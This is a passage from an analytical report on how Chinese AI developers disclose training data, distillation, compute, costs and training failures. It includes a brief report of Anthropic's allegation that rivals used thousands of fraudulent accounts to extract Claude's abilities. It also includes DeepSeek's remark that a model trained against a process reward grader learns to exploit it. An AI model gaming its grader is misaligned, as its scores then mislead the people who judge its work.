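Tencent also generated more than 800,000 programming examples and tested each by running the code. It produced 100,000 examples in each of six major languages, including Python and Java, and 10,000 in each less common language. The full fine-tuning set had 3 million examples, but Tencent doesn't say how many were synthetic.

DeepSeek collected thousands of long worked solutions to train R1 on before reinforcement learning. The methods it tried included showing a model one long solution and asking for more, asking models directly for answers that included reflection and checking, and having people tidy up the outputs of R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model. Later in training, DeepSeek used about 800,000 further examples, roughly 600,000 of them on reasoning.

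Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 includes a rarer disclosure, a test of whether the synthetic data helped. Moonshot had a model rewrite factual texts in different styles, so that K2 could train on the same facts repeatedly without memorizing the wording. Models trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Models trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9% correctly. Both were trained on the facts the same number of times, so the rewriting probably caused the gain.

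### The companies' own users

The giants hold records that no startup can match, including WeChat messages, Baidu searches, Alipay payments and Meituan orders, but this is not evidence that they train on them. Some of the data, such as payment records, would probably make poor training text because it contains little language. Messages and searches would be much more useful, but also more sensitive.

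In the TurboS report, Tencent sorts its fine-tuning data into 13 topics and says where some of it came from: textbooks, exams and competitions for mathematics; public code repositories for programming; and public or licensed sources for logic. It also says it bought some of the multi-turn conversations. It doesn't mention WeChat or any other Tencent service, so the report leaves open whether their data was used.

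Tencent's newer documents describe closer ties between the model and the company's products, but they don't make the source of the training data any clearer. Tencent writes that it designs Hy4 together with CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, its assistants for programming and office work. Through WorkBuddy, Hy4 can draw on a user's chats, emails, documents, calendars and meetings in Tencent's workplace app, WeCom. Tencent presents this access as a feature for the user, not as a way of collecting training data. But it writes that the financial training tasks were "derived from real-world scenarios", and those scenarios could have come from employees, paid experts or customers.

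DeepSeek discloses somewhat more. It says on its disclosure page that its researchers produce the question-and-answer pairs for post-training and that a small part may be based on what users typed. It says it removes identifying details from such material and lets users opt out. It doesn't say how many pairs this involves or which models were trained on them.

Privacy terms add little information about training data. DeepSeek's policy lists prompts, uploaded files, feedback and chat history among the data it collects. The Stanford team gave DeepSeek no credit for this on the two indicators about user data in training, because the list doesn't show which of these data DeepSeek used to build the model. Any giant's terms would have the same problem, since a clause allowing a company to improve its services with user content doesn't establish that the content reached a particular model. A plain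 denial would be more useful and could be short. The Stanford team's example of a satisfactory answer includes a clause stating that the developer does not train on data from its other products.

### Distillation inside a company

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model. It is an ordinary technique, and both companies openly describe using it with their own models. Tencent, for example, says it used Hunyuan-T1 to complete failed solutions.

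DeepSeek made distillation central to V4. It trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then combined their skills in a single model. The single model, or student, writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities toward those of the expert models, or teachers. At each point in an answer, the student tries to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

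D(S ‖ T) = Σᵥ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)]

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and a teacher give to token v. The result is zero when they agree, and grows when the student favors tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

DeepSeek used a version that covers the full vocabulary, so it needed the teacher's probability for each of roughly 128,000 possible tokens. A developer has these numbers for models it runs itself, but a commercial chat service normally returns only the text of an answer. American developers are complaining about the simpler practice of collecting a rival's answers and using them as training examples. The method described for V4 is therefore unlikely to be what they object to.

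### What DeepSeek says about OpenAI's answers

In the supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, published in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that some of the web pages it had crawled contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the V3 base model might have picked up knowledge from other powerful models indirectly. DeepSeek also wrote that it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI during the cooldown phase, the last part of pretraining, and that all the data in that phase came from web crawling.

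The explanation is plausible because people post chatbot answers online, and any developer that crawls the web after 2022 will collect some. Even a small share can matter. If 0.1% of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens came from OpenAI's models, that would be about 15 billion tokens. DeepSeek gave no figure, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

The denial is also narrow, covering only intentional use, one phase of pretraining and one American company. DeepSeek's statement that it used no synthetic data for the base model is broader, but it still covers only pretraining. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, partly on data from V3's own fine-tuning, and the Stanford assessors found that the company had not fully explained how it acquired the data for that step. A rival model's answers would be most valuable in post-training, because a few hundred thousand good examples can noticeably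 change how a model reasons.

### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was continuing to distill American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running large campaigns to extract the abilities of its model Claude. According to Anthropic, the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

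Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, mostly about programming and tool use, and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. In some of these alleged exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind an answer step by step. In others, it had Claude grade answers, which could provide the scores needed for reinforcement learning.

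These numbers are tiny compared with pretraining data but large for a fine-tuning set. Thirteen million exchanges would be more than four times the 3 million examples Tencent used to fine-tune TurboS. But not every exchange becomes a training example, and a company may query a rival's model for other reasons, such as comparing it with its own.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and information from other companies. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, summarized this evidence but didn't publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the allegation directly. They also can't directly check what the developers say about their training data.

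DeepSeek's statement in the *Nature* supplement doesn't answer Anthropic's accusation, because it came five months earlier and concerned an older model and a different American company. Moonshot's report on K2 and MiniMax's on M1, both from mid-2025, are also too early to settle it. DeepSeek published the V4 report two months after the accusation, but its section on data construction doesn't mention the outputs of other companies' models. The closest it comes is the filter for mass-produced web text, which might remove a site filled with machine-written articles but could easily miss a good chatbot answer posted on a forum. The filter also doesn't apply to answers that a developer requested itself.

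Anthropic named three startups and no giants. This is weak evidence that the giants behave differently, because a developer can only name the companies it has traced. Giants with many in-house experts may have less need for answers from a rival's model, but the reports contain too little about post-training data to test this.

### What a missing mixture hides

The most immediate problem is contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions appear in the training data. If researchers can't search the data for those questions, contamination "can only be inferred indirectly", as Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) write in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Even developers that search their own data can miss leaks, because the usual methods look for matching strings of words.

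Methods that look for matching sentences miss translated test questions. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of the material was translated from English. Tencent and DeepSeek both report scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, and on MGSM, which contains some of the same problems in other languages. A model that had seen the English questions in training might do better on the translations.

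Tencent's account gives some reason to ask whether its model saw benchmark questions during training. The company took mathematics problems for fine-tuning from textbooks, exams and competitions, the same kinds of sources that benchmark authors use. It also kept some ordinary web text in the annealing stage, partly to stop the base model from drifting into writing test-like questions. Training on exam-style material is legitimate, but only the data could show whether that material included actual test questions.

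Researchers can learn a little about training data from open weights. Tencent released the pretrained base version of Hy4 along with the finished model, 凤凰网 reported. A researcher can give a base model the first half of a benchmark question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, the question was very probably in the training data, but a failure doesn't rule that out, because the model may have learned from the question without memorizing it.

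Copyright is harder to examine from outside. DeepSeek names e-books as one of V3's two data sources but doesn't list them, so an author can't look up whether a particular book was used. It also doesn't say how it obtained the books, and the Stanford assessors couldn't tell whether it had crawled them or taken them from an existing collection. On its disclosure page, DeepSeek says it also licenses data from third parties. It doesn't identify the third parties or explain how this fits with a base model trained only on web pages and e-books, though the licensed data may have gone into other models or later training.

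DeepSeek also doesn't give any language's share of V4's training data, though it says it enlarged the multilingual collection. With 33 trillion tokens, the difference between 10% and 30% Chinese text would be 6.6 trillion tokens, more than the whole Olmo 3 mixture. Users can test how well the model handles Indonesian or Swahili, but they can't tell whether a weak result comes from too little text, low-quality text or something later in training.

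Outsiders can examine training data much more closely when it is public. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) analyzes the tokens in several public collections of Chinese text and traces where each collection came from and how its creators filtered it. The collections include MAP-CC, the main Chinese source for the 2-billion-parameter model CT-LLM, and WanJuan, which was part of the training data for the InternLM models. A similar audit of Hy4 or DeepSeek-V4 would need at least a representative sample of the training text.

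## What do the reports say about compute, chips and cost?

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and Chinese developers usually disclose only some of the hardware, time and cost involved. For V3, DeepSeek disclosed the type of chip, the number of chips, the hours and a cost for the whole training run. The table below includes no later model with all four disclosed for its full training, and DeepSeek disclosed none of them for V4.

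The V3 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the R1 figures from the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper. Those for MiniMax-M1 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering training their own model. Ant published its figures in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), its report on Ling-Plus, seven months before Ling 2.0 came out. Meituan's figures come from the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) and the launch of LongCat-2.0. A dash means that a figure is missing.

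| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Training time | Stated cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 | 2.788 million GPU-hours | $5.576 million | final training run |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nvidia H800 | 512 | 147,000 GPU-hours | $294,000 | post-training only |
| DeepSeek-V4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | Nvidia H800 | – | – | – | – |
| MiniMax-M1 | Nvidia H800 | 512 | 3 weeks, or 258,000 GPU-hours | $0.53 million | reinforcement learning only |
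| ERNIE 4.5 | Nvidia H800 | 2,016 | – | – | – |
| Ling-Plus | five unnamed types | – | – | 5.08 to 6.35 million yuan per trillion tokens | chip time for pretraining |
| LongCat-Flash | unnamed | "tens of thousands" | 30 days | – | – |
| LongCat-2.0 | unnamed Chinese chips | about 50,000 | just over a month | – | – |

The stated costs exclude salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. The table omits Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, so it can't show whether the giants as a group publish less about compute than the startups.

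### A check that outsiders can make

Readers can test a claim about training time if they know the model's active parameters, the number of tokens and the top speed of the chip. Pretraining takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The formula omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, so it underestimates the compute for models trained on very long inputs.

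DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, which means each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. Its H800 chips can do at most 989 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so they ran at about 35% of that peak.

That rate is believable for a large training run, but it depends on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits and in theory doubles the chip's speed. Against the doubled peak, the rate is about 17%.

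The check can only detect a reported figure that is too low to be physically possible. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the hours, the chips would have had to run well above their peak speed. But if it had used ten times as many hours as it reported, the formula wouldn't reveal it, because chips can always run below their peak speed. The check also assumes that the token count is correct.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and compares them with the 30.84 million GPU-hours Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for that model, about 11.6 times the estimate for V3, and Meta's GPU-hours are also about 11.6 times V3's pretraining hours. DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as much useful work per hour as Meta's, which makes the V3 figure look much less strange. V3 took fewer GPU-hours almost entirely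 because it needed fewer operations, since it uses 37 billion parameters for each token and the largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar total by a different method, using a rule of thumb for how much data a model of V3's size needs. It estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The estimate of hours depends on an assumed working speed for the chips, so the match supports DeepSeek's figure but doesn't prove it.

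### The same check for three giants

LongCat-Flash uses 27 billion parameters per token on average, and Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens. Training therefore required at least 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as V3. Meituan says that training took 30 days on "tens of thousands of accelerators", but doesn't give the type of chip or an exact number. In the November audit, the report received credit for stating its computing power, but its figures are too imprecise to calculate chip-hours.

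Meituan's figures do allow a rough inference about the chips. To finish training in 30 days, the whole cluster had to perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, about 3,600 chips would have been enough. If Meituan used 20,000, the smallest number that "tens of thousands" normally covers, each chip averaged only about 60 trillion operations a second, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's rate.

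Faults don't explain the difference, because Meituan reports that 98.48% of the time went into the final result, which leaves about 11 hours lost in the month. The training chips were probably much slower than H800s. Meituan names the H800 only as the chip it used to run the finished model, and says it kept memory use below 60 gigabytes per chip during training, which would suit a chip with less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. This is an inference from one vague phrase, though, and the cluster may also have been used for other work that month.

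Ant does not name its chips but gives more of their properties than any other developer in the table. It labels five types A to E and lists each one's peak speed, memory and hourly price. Device D, the fastest, has the same peak as an H800 and costs 27.5 yuan an hour. Ant estimates that training Ling-Plus on a trillion tokens with device D costs about 6.35 million yuan, which would pay for about 231,000 chip-hours. Ling-Plus has 28.8 billion active parameters, so training on a trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. To finish in that many chip-hours, each chip would average about 208 trillion operations a second, or 21% of its peak.

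Ant's main claim is that a cheaper set of chips cuts the cost by 20%, to about 5.08 million yuan per trillion tokens. Ant doesn't say which devices the set contains. The chips would have run at about 18% of their peak if the set were device A alone, or 36% if it were device E alone, and neither figure is implausible.

The saving also depends on the comparison Ant chose. If device D had run at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, training on a trillion tokens would have cost about 3.9 million yuan, less than on the cheaper chips. This comparison is not entirely fair to Ant, because DeepSeek used FP8 and trained a different model, but it suggests that the 20% saving reflects Ant's own software in early 2025 and is weak evidence about cheap chips in general. Ant may also have used the cheaper chips because the faster ones were hard to get, since its table ranks device D fourth of the five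 for availability.

Baidu reports a chip utilization of 47% for its largest ERNIE 4.5 language model, which uses 47 billion parameters per token. Readers can't check this figure because Baidu gives the type and number of chips but not the training time or token count.

Western developers also leave out figures needed to check training compute. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, OpenAI gave 2.1 million GPU-hours for its open-weight model gpt-oss but no token count. The developers of Apertus-70B, a fully open Swiss model, gave both figures, which imply that training ran at about 29% of the chips' peak speed.

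### What the headline costs leave out

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of this, teaching the model to handle longer inputs for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek writes in the same passage that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", which many people left out when they repeated the number.

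In one of those experiments, DeepSeek tested FP8 before using it for V3. It trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens, once with FP8 and once at higher precision. By the formula, the two runs together would have taken about 200,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed, more than DeepSeek reports for all of R1's post-training.

Buying the chips would also cost far more than renting them for one run. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, eleven times the rental figure for V3. The rental price better measures what one run used, since the chips remain available for the next model, but the purchase price is more relevant to a company working out what it would need to start.

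The $294,000 for R1 covers only the further training of V3, including the training of R1-Zero. Someone starting from scratch would also have to pay for V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million, excluding research costs. DeepSeek also taught V3 to reason partly with outputs from an R1-series model, and the $10,000 for V3's post-training doesn't include the cost of building that model.

MiniMax's $0.53 million figure for M1 covers only reinforcement learning, which used 512 H800s for three weeks at about the same hourly rent that DeepSeek assumed. It excludes the model that MiniMax started from and the 7.5 trillion tokens of extra pretraining done before reinforcement learning. With 46 billion active parameters, that extra pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $3.4 million, more than six times MiniMax's figure.

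Outsiders can't check the reinforcement learning figures for R1 or M1 with the formula, because neither company gives the total number of tokens its model generated.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek set the standard for disclosure, but it disclosed much less about V4. The November audit found no compute figure in the *DeepSeek-V4* report, though the report is full of engineering detail. For instance, it states that one change to the architecture added 6.7% to the running time of a training stage, and it tells chip makers how much bandwidth a chip needs for a given amount of computing power.

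Some of the missing figures can be estimated because DeepSeek published parameter and token counts. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. The smaller Flash model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. If DeepSeek had used H800s at V3's speed, V4-Pro would have needed roughly 7.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $16 million to rent.

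This estimate could be well off. DeepSeek trained V4 on inputs of up to a million tokens, where the formula is least reliable, and it may have used newer chips. Training was also unstable, so DeepSeek sometimes had to return to an earlier saved state and repeat work that the formula doesn't count. Post-training is even harder to estimate, since it involved several expert models as well as the final one. It made up almost none of V3's budget, which is unlikely to be true of V4.

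### LongCat-2.0

Meituan presented LongCat-2.0 as the first model with more than a trillion parameters to be trained entirely on Chinese chips. According to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, the launch material described a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips that processed more than a trillion tokens a day. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) adds that pretraining took a little over a month. The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives more than 35 trillion tokens and "millions of accelerator-days".

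These numbers are reasonably consistent. At a trillion tokens a day, processing 35 trillion tokens takes 35 days, and 50,000 chips running for 35 days make 1.75 million accelerator-days. A 40-day run would make two million. All the numbers come from Meituan, so their consistency doesn't confirm that they are accurate.

With 48 billion active parameters, the model took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, close to the estimate for V4-Pro. Each chip averaged roughly 60 trillion operations a second, which is less than a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800 and about the same as the estimate for LongCat-Flash with 20,000 chips. *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (赵, 2026) reports that Meituan's team had been adapting its software to domestic chips since 2023. The similarity between the two Meituan models is consistent with that account but doesn't establish that Meituan used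 the same chips for both.

The utilization rate remains unknown because Meituan doesn't name the chip, and calculating the rate requires the chip's peak speed. The company's own efficiency figures are all relative. 杨 reports that Meituan raised utilization "1.5 times" and cut the average daily rate of failures by more than 70%, with no starting level for either. The team conceded that Chinese chips still trail the best foreign ones individually, as 赵 reports, but said they were accurate enough to train a large model.

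Meituan released LongCat-2.5 on November 2, 2026. The model has the same total size as LongCat-2.0, and Meituan again trained it entirely on Chinese chips, according to 秦 (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*. Meituan says that software changes raised the amount of work per chip by 86% in one kind of fine-tuning on long inputs. The figure is relative to a standard method, so readers still can't work out how fast the chips ran. 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) does report that the chip has less than 80 gigabytes of memory.

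Two clues suggest that Huawei supplied the chips. According to Shen, Meituan said that Huawei's software for communication between chips made the training more stable. 数智前线, citing its own unnamed sources, reported that the cluster consisted of Huawei's Ascend chips. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed that their hardware supports the model. These confirmations don't show whose chips Meituan used for training, because running a finished model is much easier than training one.

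### Do export controls explain what developers name?

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to sell in China under these rules, but the US restricted that chip too a year later. The H800 is the only chip that developers name in the table. A Chinese company could have bought H800s legally in the first half of 2023, so it risks little by naming them.

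*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips. A developer that used chips it was not supposed to have would keep quiet about them. But a developer might also keep quiet to stop rivals from learning the size of its cluster, or to avoid another argument about cost like the one that followed V3. Any of these reasons could explain the omissions in V4's report.

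DeepSeek's V4 report names chips but doesn't identify the ones used for training. DeepSeek writes that it tested a method for running mixture-of-experts models on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Shen reports that V4-Pro relied on Chinese chips only for inference (running the finished model), and 数智前线 cites media reports that training still used Nvidia hardware. The mention of Huawei could easily mislead readers into thinking that V4 was trained on its chips.

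Chinese politics, by contrast, give companies a reason to announce that they use domestic chips. An AI investor whom 赵 interviewed said the state encourages the use of these chips, and that companies that use them may gain support such as industrial partnerships. The chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek told investors that firms able to train entirely on Chinese hardware would find a growing market among government and corporate customers. This helps explain why Meituan made the chips the focus of its launch.

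Meituan doesn't explain why it left out the supplier's name. It may have been wary of US export rules. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself violate those rules, which gave a listed company with foreign investors some reason to be vague. The English model card is vaguer than the Chinese launch. It refers to "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip built for one kind of work) and "alternative hardware platforms", and doesn't mention China.

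Other organizations have disclosed more. In June 2026 a Shenzhen college, working with Huawei and two research institutions, announced that it had further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. 赵 reports that the college gave a utilization of more than 30%, the kind of figure that Meituan withheld. Huawei was a partner and the city government publicized the project, so the college and its partners had more to gain from naming the chip and probably less to lose abroad.

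Baidu has a commercial reason to be open about its chips, since a flagship model is good advertising for the chips used to train it. 数智前线 reports that Baidu trained ERNIE 5.1 on chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin, which is preparing to list on the stock market.

Ant's report is the hardest to explain politically. Ant withheld the names of all five of its chips, including the fast ones, even though device D's specifications match those of a well-known Nvidia product. If Ant had only wanted to protect a Chinese supplier, it could have named the American chips.

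### What investors learn

Company accounts and listing documents show total spending, which model reports omit. MiniMax's Hong Kong listing prospectus reported research and development expenses of about $180 million for the first nine months of 2025. The $0.53 million for M1's reinforcement learning is about 0.3% of that. Including the estimated $3.4 million for the extra pretraining raises M1's share to about 2%.

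The rest of the $180 million also covers video and speech models, researchers' pay and experiments for future products, so it should not be counted as a hidden cost of M1. But MiniMax has to pay for all of that to produce a model like M1, so the prospectus is a better guide than the report to what it costs to compete.

The giants' accounts are harder to use. Tencent reported capital expenditure of about 77 billion yuan for 2024, roughly 1,900 times what DeepSeek said it cost to train V3. The total includes buildings, servers for games and messaging, and chips that Tencent rents to cloud customers, and it does not show the share spent on Hunyuan models. Capital expenditure is also hard to match to a particular model, because a company records the purchase of a chip in one year, spreads the cost over several, and may use the chip for a dozen models during that time.

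Companies sometimes give investors information about chip supply that they leave out of their technical reports. In November 2025, Tencent's executives said that capital spending for the year would be lower than their earlier guidance because of the availability of AI chips. Readers can learn more from that statement about how export controls affect a technology giant than they could from benchmark scores.

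Meituan has told investors about the scale of its AI spending without giving a figure. In March 2026 its chief executive, Wang Xing, said the company had probably invested more in AI than any other Chinese company without a cloud business, 赵 reports. In August, Wang told investors that Meituan would not become a "token factory" and that its models were meant to support its main business, according to 秦. A company that doesn't sell models as a separate business has little reason to break out what they cost.

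## What do the reports admit about failures and weaknesses?

A developer that describes what went wrong can save other teams from repeating its mistakes. Giants and startups both make such admissions, which fall into four main kinds: methods the developer tried and dropped, unstable training, problems with hardware or numerical precision, and weaknesses that remain in the finished model.

The table gives one well-documented example of each kind from each group, with its disclosure depth. Ant's examples come from its March 2025 report on Ling-Plus, and Tencent's come from the model card for the Hy4 preview, both of which are outside the comparison set.

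| Kind of admission | Giants | Startups |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped method | Ant's usual tests for unfinished models (quantified in part) | MiniMax's sliding-window attention (quantified) |
| Unstable training | Ant's loss spikes (named) | DeepSeek-V4's loss spikes (named, with a partly quantified fix) |
| Precision or infrastructure fault | Meituan's lost training time (quantified) | MiniMax-M1's mismatched probabilities (quantified) |
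| Weakness of the finished model | Hy4 preview's slow, over-checked answers (named) | DeepSeek-V4's writing and office work (quantified in part) |

The startups' examples are generally more detailed, but the table omits Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi and Moonshot, so it can't show which group is more candid overall.

### Methods tried and dropped

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two methods that DeepSeek abandoned. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether a step was correct. It also writes that a model trained against such a grader inevitably learns to exploit it.

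The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, while DeepSeek's models choose among roughly 128,000 tokens at every step. DeepSeek limited how far each branch of the search could grow, but the model then tended to get stuck on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The search also needed a second model to estimate which branches were promising, and that model was hard to train.

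DeepSeek gives its reasons but no scores or computing time for either attempt, so the disclosure counts as named. Another team can't tell whether DeepSeek spent a week or six months on tree search. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the methods can't work. Researchers have still found the account useful. For example, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) represents research projects as graphs and uses R1 as one of its cases.

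DeepSeek also reports that reinforcement learning failed on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive without improving on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. DeepSeek concludes that the method needs a large model, but size alone doesn't explain the failures. In another experiment in the same report, a 7-billion-parameter model that specialized in mathematics scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version.

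MiniMax gives more evidence about a method it dropped, called lightning attention. It built its 2025 models MiniMax-01 and M1 mostly on this method, which keeps a running summary of the text and needs less computation than full attention. In full attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025.

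MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* On the standard tests of the time, the design that needed less computation had looked as good as full attention, but in larger models it was clearly worse at questions that require several steps of reasoning. MiniMax devised tests for this weakness and improved the design until the gap seemed to close, but the company didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model.

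MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention for M2, in which part of the model compares each token only with a limited number of recent ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from May 2026, includes these results:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
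| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation learned from the prompt (one direction) | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A team that checked only the first three rows would have seen no loss. After fine-tuning, the results were more mixed. The sliding-window model did better on one customer-service test (67.5 against 62.3) and much worse on another (21.0 against 32.5).

MiniMax's explanation is that the attention patterns a model uses to find and copy earlier passages form early in pretraining, and later training can barely change them. MiniMax couldn't keep full attention for those patterns alone because it couldn't identify them all. The lessons for another team are to run long-input tests before changing the attention method, and to be wary of changing it late in training. MiniMax leaves open the possibility that sliding windows can work, and recommends studying models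 that use them, such as Google's Gemma.

MiniMax later returned to attention methods that need less computing power. Its M3 model of June 2026 uses a new one that processes only selected parts of the text. According to the AI news site The Decoder, M3 needs one-twentieth of its predecessor's computing power per token on inputs of a million tokens. MiniMax says on the M3 card that the method preserves quality, but the company's experience with M2 is a good reason to want results from long, difficult tasks before accepting that claim.

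Ant's closest equivalent concerns how it measured progress. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that scores on the usual tests fluctuated too much early in pretraining to be useful. On multiple-choice questions, weak models barely distinguished between the option letters, so Ant scored the text of each option instead. Ant also found that some models misunderstood the task. One Alibaba base model didn't attempt the code completion on 12.19% of the problems in a programming benchmark. Ant's new prompts reduced the fluctuations in three small models. These findings are useful to other developers, but they reveal weaknesses in standard tests more than in Ant's own design.

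### Unstable training

The loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, should fall gradually during training. Sometimes it jumps instead, and these loss spikes can ruin a model if training doesn't recover.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes DeepSeek-V3's training as remarkably stable. V4 was much harder to train. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek writes that returning to an earlier saved state stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. It found that the spikes consistently occurred with abnormally large values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the router seemed to make the problem worse. The router and the rest of the model normally change together at each training step, so a disturbance in one can presumably destabilize the other.

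DeepSeek broke this cycle with delayed routing. At training step t, the model processes the text with its current parameters θₜ but uses expert choices computed with older parameters, θₜ₋Δₜ. The training program fetches each batch of text early, computes the expert choices then, and stores them until it needs them. This adds about 20% to the running time, so the program uses delayed routing only when it detects a spike. It goes back to a slightly earlier point in training, uses delayed routing for a while, and then returns to normal.

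DeepSeek also limited the large values directly. Each expert multiplies two intermediate results, and DeepSeek kept one between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10.

Another team could copy these limits immediately. The delayed routing would take more trial and error, because DeepSeek doesn't give the length of the delay Δt, the threshold for detecting a spike or the time spent in the delayed mode. It also doesn't say how many spikes occurred or how much computing time they wasted. It admits twice that it doesn't fully understand why either fix works.

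Ant had similar trouble in its preliminary experiments for the Ling models. The output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, often became unstable during spikes. Ant's remedy was to divide the layer's weights W by their overall size:

output = (W / ‖W‖₂) × h

where h is the internal state. Growth in the weights can then no longer inflate the scores by itself. Ant writes that this made training significantly more stable, but gives no figure for the improvement.

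Early in training, the router can also send too many tokens to a few experts. Ant prevented this by mixing random numbers into the router's scores:

ŝ = αs + (1 − α)(μ + σε), with α = min(i / W, 1)

Here s is the router's own score, i is the training step, ε is random noise, and W is the length of the warm-up (not the weights). The random part has the same mean μ and spread σ as the real scores. The choice of experts is random at the start and depends only on the router's scores by step W. The formula is exact enough for another team to use, although it would have to choose its own W.

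When a spike still occurred, Ant skipped the batch of data and tried it again later. Evidence from an earlier Google model supports this approach. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that Google's researchers saw dozens of spikes in training, and that the data they skipped caused none when they fed it to the model again. The spikes probably came from the combination of the data and the model's state at that moment, not from the data alone.

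In the same paper's training run of a 546-billion-parameter model, the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps without anyone skipping data. A developer that intervenes after every spike may therefore credit its method with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Spike counts with and without the fixes would help settle this, but neither Ant nor DeepSeek gives them.

MiniMax had other kinds of instability with M1. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that lengthening the training inputs too quickly could make the size of the updates explode, so the company extended them from 32,000 tokens to a million in four stages. During reinforcement learning, some difficult prompts also made the model repeat itself endlessly. MiniMax stopped an answer when 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a rule that another team could copy exactly.

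### Faults in precision and infrastructure

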